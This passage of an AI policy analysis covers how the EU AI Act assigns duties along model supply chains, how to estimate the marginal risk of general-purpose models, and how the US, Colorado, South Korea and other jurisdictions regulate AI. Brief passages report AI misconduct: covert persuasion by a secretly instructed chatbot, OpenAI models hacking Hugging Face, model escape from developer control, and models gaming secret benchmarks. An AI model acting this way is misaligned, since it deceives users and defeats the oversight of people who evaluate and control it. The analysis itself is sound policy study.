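This second point worries software suppliers. Suppose another company sells the summarising agent as a tool for shortening any kind of document. BSA argues that such a product should not become high-risk merely because a customer builds it into a high-risk system, and wants the guidelines to follow the division of duties in Article 25. The industry's request is reasonable here, because the draft makes clear that the combination is high-risk but not which company is its provider. Adding a sentence that identifies the provider as the company that puts the components together for the high-risk purpose would protect applicants just as well, without giving the provider's duties to the supplier of the summarising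 agent.

That sentence would not cover every agent, because the draft assumes that somebody has configured the components for a purpose. If a manager tells a general office agent to deal with the applications, the agent may summarise, score and reject them on its own, using whatever tools it finds, in a combination nobody planned. Responsibility would then depend on paragraph 12 and Article 25, that is, on how the agent's provider advertised it and whether the manager gave it a new purpose.

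### Where the chain fails

The division of duties assumes that each company knows enough to do its part, but the developer often doesn't. It may have many thousands of customers, and it can't tell the recruitment firm how well the model will judge nurses' applications in Spain because it hasn't tested the model on that task. Its documentation can cover only general matters, such as the languages the model handles well, how much text it accepts and which mistakes are common.

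The recruitment firm has the opposite problem. It knows how the model will be used but cannot look inside it. The firm can check its own fine-tuning data, but not the trillions of words the model first learned from, and the developer's public summary of that text will not show whether it was full of prejudice against older workers. The firm can still count the tool's mistakes, and this is a sound method as long as the model stays the same. But if the developer replaces the model behind its online service in May, the firm's results from March may no longer hold.

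A firm that downloads a model avoids this last difficulty, because it can keep the same copy for as long as it likes. But it may get less documentation, because the Act exempts developers of many open-source models from writing any.

Fine-tuning adds a further problem, which is that several companies can contribute to one fault. Suppose the firm's tool shows the same gap as the ranking tool tested earlier, missing 35% of suitable women but only 15% of suitable men. The firm suspects its own fine-tuning, but also one employer's job description, which asks for an unbroken career. It runs the test again with and without each of them. In this invented result, the men's rate stays at 15% throughout, and the women's rate changes as follows:

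| Suitable women missed | Standard job description | Employer's job description |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 22% |
| Fine-tuned model | 26% | 35% |

The гap between women and men in the finished tool is 20 percentage points. Five of those points were present before the firm fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning alone adds six, and the employer's wording alone adds two. The remaining seven appear only when the two are combined, perhaps because fine-tuning made the model give more weight to phrases like "unbroken career". No calculation can assign those seven points to one company. The firm can't run the comparison unless the developer still offers the original version.

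The Act avoids this question by assigning duties by role, regardless of who caused the fault. The recruitment firm is the provider, so it must lower the miss rate before selling the tool, by retraining the model, adding controls or switching to another model. This rule is sensible for preventing harm, because no other company sees both the model's behaviour and its use in recruitment. It works less well when the fault lies deep in the original model, because the firm can then mask the fault but not fix it. The rule also does not determine who should pay if a rejected applicant sues.

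The law already provides some remedies. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to set out in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. The AI Office may recommend standard terms for these agreements. Useful terms for the recruitment firm would include a fixed version of the model for a stated period, notice before any change, access to the original version for comparison, and a duty on both sides to share fault reports. Standard terms matter most to customers like the clinic, which has no power to negotiate with a large developer.

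A contract could also use the distinction Sun and colleagues draw between model and system to specify who maintains what. The recruitment firm would be responsible for its instructions to the model and its ranking rules, and the developer for the parameters it supplied. Both would still have shaped any fine-tuned parameters, so the firm could keep a record of its training data and of test results before and after fine-tuning. An authority could then at least see what changed and when.

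## Whether general-purpose models pose different risks from specific-purpose systems today

The AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models as well as on the companies that build products with those models. The duties on developers are worthwhile only if the models create dangers that product rules would not cover. Some researchers think today's models create few such dangers.

### The argument that the risks differ little

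AI usually harms people when somebody uses it for a particular purpose. Suppose an employer rejects a well-qualified woman because its software marked her down for a career break. The harm is the same whether the software is a simple scoring formula or a large language model, and so is the discrimination law that protects her. Laws on lending, medical devices and fraud also apply regardless of the type of AI. A regulator that wants fairer hiring should therefore check hiring decisions, since examining the underlying model would reveal little about them. A model that makes an existing crime slightly easier justifies little new regulation.

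Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, defend much of this view. Their example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary, and the danger is in the linked page, which the model has no access to. A model could reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails, so Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

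They make a similar point about biological weapons. Information about pathogens was already online, and the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing the pathogen and spreading it. An attacker would mostly ask questions about ordinary biology, so guaranteeing that a model never helped one would mean making it refuse all questions about bioengineering.

Narayanan and Kapoor make exceptions for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used, and for copyrighted text that a model has memorised. They also listed non-consensual intimate images at first, but withdrew the example because a model lacks the information to determine whether the person shown has consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to block all nude images, since users would lose much less than if all emails were blocked.

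That concession points to the argument's main weakness. Cullen O'Keefe argues in a 2024 reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it. The best place depends on how many harmless requests a model would have to refuse to stop a harmful one. That number is very large for phishing but much smaller for detailed help with making a virus more contagious, because few people have a legitimate reason to ask for such help.

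### Marginal risk and how to estimate it

Marginal risk is the risk a technology adds beyond what existing tools already make possible:

Marginal risk = risk with the model − risk without it

A chatbot that repeats facts about a toxin from an online encyclopaedia adds almost nothing, however alarming its answer looks. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for estimating marginal risk. They had in mind models that anyone can download, but the method works for others. The table applies it to phishing, with invented numbers:

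| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Criminals email office workers to make them pay false invoices |
| Estimate the existing risk | They send 100,000 emails a year and 1% succeed, which makes 1,000 frauds |
| Describe existing defences | Spam filters, whose effect the 1% already includes |
| Look for evidence of added risk | With the model, they send 150,000 emails and 1.2% succeed, which makes 1,800 frauds |
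| Judge how easily defences can improve | Better filters stop a third of these frauds, leaving 1,200 |
| State the uncertainty | The success rate with the model could be anywhere from 1% to 1.5% |

The marginal risk is 1,200 − 1,000 = 200 frauds a year. It would be zero at a success rate of 1% and 500 at 1.5%. It also depends on what would have happened without the model. If companies would have bought the better filters anyway, there would have been only 667 frauds without the model, so the marginal risk would be 533.

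Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues examined seven studies of possible misuse and found that six had left out or only partly completed some of the steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools. Without that baseline, a study cannot establish either that a model adds danger or that it is harmless.

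A poor choice of baseline can also hide a growing risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) contrasts a baseline without modern AI with one that already includes the most dangerous models available. Suppose ten companies each release a model that raises the risk of some attack by 10% over the model before it. Each company can call its contribution small, but the total risk is now about 2.6 times what it was (1.1¹⁰).

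Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI said they might relax their safeguards if a rival released a similarly capable model with weaker ones, provided this added little to the overall danger. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

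The companies' reasoning works best for determined attackers, who will use the least protected model, but it works badly for accidents. If one company's chatbot sometimes gives dangerous health advice, more people will get such advice when a second company also weakens its safeguards. Williams and colleagues add that the AI Act does not make clear whether a company may use its competitors as a baseline when assessing safety risks.

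Marginal risk is the right measure of whether a new model makes the world more dangerous. For a regulator, the best baseline is usually the world before modern AI, because that comparison shows the combined effect of many releases. Comparing the model with existing ones is a useful supplement, for instance when deciding whether delaying a particular release would achieve anything.

### Four differences in the technology

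Wang and colleagues share the view that harm depends on use, but they do not regard general-purpose models as larger versions of hiring software. They describe four differences:

- **Generality.** The many uses of one model have no common purpose that a rule could protect.
- **Evaluation.** Without a defined task to test, developers measure broad abilities such as reasoning. These may predict little about a real task, and small changes in instructions can alter the result.
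- **New legal concerns.** A hiring tool outputs a score. A general-purpose model outputs text, images and voices, which can copy protected works, defame people or impersonate them. It could also help somebody develop weapons. Each problem has its own body of law and its own experts.
- **A distributed supply chain.** The maker of a specific-purpose tool often works with its customer and can foresee the harm, while a general-purpose developer may be several companies removed from it.

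The last difference makes it harder to decide who should pay for harm. American courts generally hold a component's supplier liable only if the component was defective, the supplier substantially helped fit it into the product, or the fitting made it defective. That rule works if a court can distinguish the component from the finished product. Wang and colleagues argue that once another company has fine-tuned a model, a court can no longer separate the original from the changes.

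Wang and colleagues conclude from these differences that general-purpose models are a poor target for regulation. They criticise a Californian bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause critical harm. They argue that such an assessment would leave out the users, products and organisations that determine whether harm occurs. The technical differences between general-purpose models and other systems are therefore not enough to justify regulating the models themselves.

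But Wang and colleagues write that general-purpose AI carries a risk of catastrophic harm that specific-purpose AI does not, and they accept technical triggers for that risk under strict conditions. Their argument is therefore stronger against broad rules for every model than against rules for a few extreme dangers. What current models can do determines how many dangers belong in that group.

### Persuasion in experiments and in daily use

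Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, chatted in writing with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unpolitical. The table gives the average shift compared with that group:

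| Persuader | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics. They took a minute and a half to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come largely from the number of factual claims it can fit into a conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

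In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

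Participants in these experiments had agreed to a political conversation, which few people seek from a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla therefore built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026). After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.

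Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to rule out no effect. A single, openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points. The hidden campaign had few opportunities to persuade, since only a third of its targets had seen the subject mentioned after five weeks. Even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% never saw the subject mentioned.

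Current models are better than experts at persuasion, but people's habits limit how much persuasion takes place. That limit supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on context. However, those habits could change, and a popular chatbot can reach more people than any canvassing firm. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including ones about baseball. If a hidden campaign moves opinion by 1 percentage point, a company with 50 million users could change 500,000 minds by editing one set of instructions.

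A model's risk also depends on its abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, cites a study in which each tenfold increase in training compute made models about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive. A regulator could therefore expect the risk from persuasion to grow as new models are trained with more compute, even if their stated uses stay the same.

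### Software flaws and cryptography

Criminals and security teams used automated tools to look for software flaws long before language models existed. In a 2024 estimate that is now out of date, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues judged that downloadable models added little risk here, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically.

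*International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and an intrusion in which an attacker used AI for 80–90% of the work. Using evidence from before December 2025, the report concluded that AI had mainly sped up or scaled up existing kinds of attack. It could not establish how much AI had affected the number of attacks, and it identified no reports of a fully autonomous attack in the real world. The report predates the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026.

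More than 100,000 software flaws were recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

If that share has held steady, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled, since 1.4% of 50,000 flaws is 700 and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. AI did not necessarily cause 700 additional attacks, because attackers might have found some of those flaws themselves, and owners can repair a flaw once they know about it. But repairs are slow. In Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI, VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws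 Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

Cryptography provides stronger evidence of a new kind of risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave breaking encryption as an example of a task that required abilities AI still lacked. On 5 December 2026, *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

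Human mathematicians also discover weaknesses in encryption, so the harm would be familiar. But here the dangerous knowledge existed before anyone outside the companies had used the models, so there was no customer with a stated purpose and no deployer to be responsible for oversight. A rule about uses would not have applied, while a rule about capabilities could have required the companies to test for this ability, secure the results and tell the authorities. The companies voluntarily told the US government first.

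### Biological weapons and specialised tools

Biology is the clearest example of how an AI system can have dangerous abilities without being general-purpose. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one study rated 23% of the highest-performing AI tools for biology as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. Another study found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Researchers have also used a specialised model to design a substantially modified virus, although it infects only bacteria.

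A general-purpose chatbot can help people solve laboratory problems even if they could not operate a specialised tool. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts at solving problems with virology laboratory procedures. AI agents can now also operate some specialised tools for their users. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

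Evidence that such help leads to a usable weapon is mixed. Earlier studies found that people using AI did little or no better than people using only the internet, but these studies were small and tested weaker models, so they provide little evidence about current ones. A more recent study, using models without the relevant safeguards, found that AI helped substantially with harmless tasks chosen to resemble weapons work. But an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, as Narayanan and Kapoor stress. Rules for general-purpose models alone would miss specialised tools such as ESM3. If the rules covered only uses, they would take effect after an attacker had already received the help.

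### Why expected harm does not settle the matter

A regulator might hope to compare all these risks by calculating their expected harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of 100,000 applicants a year. A general-purpose model carries a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of an event that kills a million people. The expected yearly harm is:

- Hiring tool: 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000 wrongful rejections
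- Model: 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths

To compare rejections with deaths, the regulator has to put a value on both. At €5,000 for a rejection and €3 million for a death, the tool causes €10 million of harm and the model €300 million, 30 times as much. This seems to justify much stricter rules for the model, but the result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure:

| Yearly chance of the event | Expected deaths | Expected harm |
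|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | €3 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | €300 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | €3 million |

In the last row, the model causes less expected harm than the hiring tool. The regulator can check the tool's error rate by having experts review 2,000 applications. If they find 40 wrongful rejections, the true rate is probably between 1.5% and 2.7%. The regulator would learn almost nothing about the yearly chance of a disaster by waiting to see whether the model causes one. The probability of a century without a disaster is about 90% if the yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, and about 99% if it is 1 in 10,000.

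Researchers face the same difficulty with real models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) converts companies' thresholds for dangerous cyber abilities into expected annual harm to make them comparable. All its probabilities and attack numbers are illustrative assumptions, and the paper calls for better evidence to replace them.

How strict a rule should be also depends on how much harm it would prevent and what it would cost, so even exact estimates of the risks would not be enough to decide it. Suppose €1 million of testing would halve the hiring tool's errors and so prevent €5 million of harm. Suppose also that €100 million of safeguards would reduce the chance of the catastrophe by a tenth, preventing €30 million of expected harm. Only the testing would be worth its cost, although the model is the greater danger. The regulator would also have to count similar products, because a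 hundred such hiring tools would cause €1 billion of harm a year.

An average also hides the difference between a steady loss and a rare catastrophe. A rejected applicant can apply elsewhere or sue, and the company can correct the tool after its first hundred mistakes. Little can be corrected after a million deaths, and few companies could pay the compensation. Some industries therefore limit the probability of disaster directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. On that scale, the invented model would be at the upper limit even if the event killed only one person.

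Setting different kinds of rules for the two products matters more than ranking their risks. A regulator can set a maximum error rate for the hiring tool and enforce it with tests and compensation. For the general-purpose model, most of the protection has to come before release, and the regulator has to decide how much to spend on preventing something that probably won't happen.

### Where the risks are the same, larger or new

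Records of past harm are of limited use for comparing the risks of general-purpose and specific-purpose AI. An OECD database shows a sharp rise since 2021 in reported incidents involving AI-generated content. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that many incident databases rely on voluntary reports and so favour events that attract publicity. A comparison would also need to account for how often people use each kind of system, since a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will appear in more reports than a product with a thousand users, even if that product is more dangerous.

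**Unfair decisions about individuals** pose largely the same risk with either kind of AI. A person wrongly refused a job, loan or flat suffers the same loss, and application-based rules suit these cases well. The risk grows when many companies rely on the same model, because they may all make the same mistake. Suppose ten employers use independent tools that each wrongly reject 2% of suitable applicants. The chance that all ten reject the same suitable person is practically zero. If all ten tools rely on one model and share its errors completely, the chance is 2%. Testing each tool separately would not reveal this difference, because each would show a 2% error rate in both cases.

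**Fraud, sexual images, persuasion and software attacks** are familiar harms on a larger scale. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues found that downloadable image models had clearly worsened the problem of non-consensual sexual images, because people can adapt a model to depict a particular person and share it with others who have no technical skill. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without consent. Existing criminal laws cover many of these acts, but courts and police cannot easily keep up when thousands of offenders use the same tool. Safeguards in the model or image generator can therefore reduce harm even where the law is adequate.

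Some harms may grow without any single serious incident. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that daily conversations with chatbots could gradually change people's beliefs and make them more dependent on AI. It is a position paper and doesn't measure the size of the effect. If the argument is right, a regulator would need to follow users over months or years, since testing individual answers would miss the harm.

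Weapons assistance for novices, autonomous attacks and loss of control are the best candidates for new risks, though specialised biological tools also pose some of the first risk. These risks depend more on a model's abilities than on its stated purpose, and their worst outcomes would be too severe to leave to compensation afterwards. The usual method of estimating marginal risk also fails for loss of control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical frequencies and case studies to estimate how often an attack would occur without AI, and then adds the effect of AI. Loss of control has no such baseline, because it could not happen without AI.

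## How the United States, South Korea and other countries divide the rules

The AI Act is unusual in putting rules for uses and rules for capable models into a single law. Most other governments have concentrated on one kind or split the two between separate laws and levels of government. These approaches are easiest to compare by what triggers a duty, which can be how the AI is used, the model's capability (or the compute used to train it), or the size of the company.

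### Colorado's rules for decisions about people

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a general law on high-risk AI, but the law never took effect. The legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*). That date had not changed by 20 November, when Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, called it the start of the "compliance era" for automated decisions.

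The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the category of high-risk systems. It covers technology that processes personal data and is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision about a person in education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people such as job applicants.

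The tool's developer must tell employers what it is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it is known to fail. Employers must tell applicants that they use the tool. If an employer rejects an applicant, it must explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can then correct wrong data and ask for a person to reconsider the decision, to the extent "commercially reasonable".

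These duties are much lighter than the EU's. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the 2024 Act's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A company could therefore sell a tool that misses 35% of suitable women and 15% of suitable men without breaking this law, although other US anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

Colorado's statute excludes a general chatbot if no person markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use. A recruiter who pastes 40 CVs into such a chatbot clearly intends it for such a decision, so the exclusion probably no longer applies. The employer would then have to give the applicants notices and explanations. The chatbot company would not have to give the employer documentation, because that duty covers only uses for which the company marketed, configured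 or licensed the product. The European Commission's draft guidelines lead to much the same result when a provider has consistently excluded recruitment.

The state's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January and published a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks for at least 12 months between the final rules and the date the first duties take effect. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but the Chamber replies that this statement does not bind future enforcement. The complaint has some merit, because businesses will see the final rules only shortly before they have to follow them.

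California's rules on automated decisions, issued under the state's privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan notes that they apply only to businesses covered by that law, which depends partly on a business's revenue and how much personal data it handles. A company therefore has duties under these rules only if both its size and its use of automated decisions fall within them.

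### California, New York and the largest developers

California has a second AI law with a different trigger. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed its forerunner, SB 1047, in September 2024. That bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

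A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold but mainly requires developers to publish information. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, with the agreed amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP | The same |
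| Companies with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Safety framework | Describes the company's "approach" | Describes its measures "in detail" |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or sooner if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
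| Reports go to | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Compute and revenue determine which models the laws cover, and the harm figures determine which dangers a company's framework must address. These include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. Neither law covers unfair hiring, whatever its scale, or a foreseeable accident that would kill 40 people and cause $900 million in damage. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and has no such cut-off, but it leaves companies less certain about what to assess.

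Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's model is, though it is a good measure of whether the company can afford the paperwork. Suppose a start-up with sales of $100 million uses its investors' money to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In California it must publish basic information about the model and report critical incidents, but it does not need a safety framework. A company with an identical model and sales of $600 million does need one. The EU makes no such distinction, because Article 55 applies to every provider of a model with systemic risk.

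New York's legislature originally passed a ban on deploying models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but dropped it in negotiations with the governor. Neither state can therefore stop a release simply because a model is too dangerous. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but a company that publishes an honest framework and follows it has largely complied with the law.

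### Federal control without a published threshold

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An executive order issued the same month describes a much gentler arrangement. Companies may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses a "classified benchmarking process" to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The order disclaims any licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in the legal publication Lawfare in October 2026, nevertheless describes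 the result as a licensing system in practice.

That description fits the pressure on companies better than it fits the procedure. After June, developers had good reason to get the government's approval before releasing a powerful model. But a licensing system normally has published conditions, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

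The arrangement is capability-based: it uses benchmark results, not training compute or revenue. This is an advantage over the state laws, which would miss a capable distilled model trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The benchmarks could identify such a model if its developer submitted it. But without a published threshold, developers cannot tell in advance whether a model is covered, and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competing companies alike.

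The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since the questions could help attackers, and developers could train a model to do well or badly on them. It could still publish the level of ability it is concerned about. For instance, it could announce that it will examine any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in a major operating system without human help.

A separate set of federal commitments applies only to companies that have signed. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* that companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the title does not limit the accord to systems beyond human ability.

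On 3 December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have a common standard.

In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. If the department succeeds against the California and New York laws, the United States could lose its only published compute thresholds for frontier developers.

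### South Korea's separate classes

South Korea put both kinds of rule into one law, as the EU did. Its AI Basic Act and implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes the Act's three tracks: transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact systems in sensitive areas.

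South Korea's "high-impact" AI is the counterpart of the EU's high-risk systems. CSET's translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, nuclear safety, transport and the assessment of schoolchildren. One area covers evaluations that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, such as decisions about jobs and loans. The government can add other areas by decree. A system in a listed area counts as high-impact only if it could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights.

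South Korea requires companies that operate high-impact AI to have a plan to protect users, a way for people to intervene, and records of their safety measures, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Cooley, 2026). They must also make efforts to assess the AI's effect on fundamental rights before building it into a product.

"High-performance" AI is a separate class that does not depend on how a system is used. According to Chambers' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft decree set a minimum of 10²⁶ FLOP of cumulative training compute and left further criteria to the science minister. The decree counts the total number of operations used in training, although some English-language accounts give the figure as operations per second, which is a measure of a computer's speed.

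In the final version, a system must meet three conditions, which concern its compute, how advanced it is and how severe its risks are. Operators of systems that meet all three must manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can belong to both classes, in which case both sets of duties apply.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on about 21 trillion tokens, which takes roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is five times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and half of South Korea's threshold for high performance. Suppose also that a software firm builds a tool for ranking job applicants on this model. The two products would have the following status:

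| Law | The model itself | The ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed to have systemic risk | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Outside the high-performance class | Probably high-impact |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Not a frontier model | Not covered |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Not covered merely for being powerful | Covered from January 2027 |
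| US executive order of June 2026 | Depends on classified benchmarks | No separate rule |

The EU, South Korea and Colorado treat the ranking tool similarly because all three list employment decisions. Only the EU definitely places extra safety duties on the model. South Korea's class, or those of California and New York, could apply only if the developer doubled the training compute.

The EU's lower figure will cover some models that pose little unusual danger, but their providers can argue that the presumption is wrong. South Korea's rules are more likely to miss dangerous models, because a model must meet all three conditions, and one below 10²⁶ FLOP is excluded whatever tests of its abilities show. But the condition about how advanced a system is should let older models drop out as the technology improves, which the EU's fixed figure does not do.

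IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticises the threshold because "very few models will ever meet the criteria". It also objects that a company using an AI does not have to take any separate measures if the original developer has met its obligations. The rule saves small firms a lot of work that the EU would require, but it relies on a developer that may never have tested its model for the company's use, such as assessing job applications.

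South Korea was the first individual country to impose safety duties on frontier AI, but the EU's duties had applied since August 2025. Korean officials described theirs as a world first, as Jie (2026) reports in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The government promised a grace period of at least a year for investigations and fines, according to Yoo (2026), so the law will not be seriously tested before 2027.

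### How twenty jurisdictions define general-purpose AI

The EU and South Korea are exceptions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 19 countries and the EU. It covers places that matter as markets or rule-makers but have no frontier AI developer, which excludes the United States and China. The sample includes Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria and Switzerland.

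Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched official texts for rules on systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and serious incident reporting. An AI model helped extract many of the passages, and a researcher checked each one against the original. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction. When a complete search found no rules, the researchers recorded that as a result.

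They found 101 relevant laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, containing 382 provisions on the four subjects. Only 85 of these provisions (22%) are binding. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of the 85, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own.

Seventeen jurisdictions together have 52 definitions of general-purpose AI or something close to it. Most describe what a model produces rather than what it can do. The term "generative AI" appears in 27 definitions and "general-purpose AI" in only eight. Just over two thirds of the definitions do not mention the ability to perform a variety of tasks, which is central to the AI Act's definition. Only the EU and South Korea attach duties to a measurable property of the model.

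Singapore's framework for generative AI defines its subject entirely by the type of output. It therefore covers a small program that only writes birthday verses but not a highly capable model that generates no content. This definition suits rules on labelling or deepfakes, where the output is the problem. It is useless for deciding which models need testing for weapons or cyber risks, because it treats the weakest and the strongest text generators alike.

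Governments show the same preference in what they forbid. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful result. About half of the prohibitions on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities, and none specifies a level of ability at which it applies.

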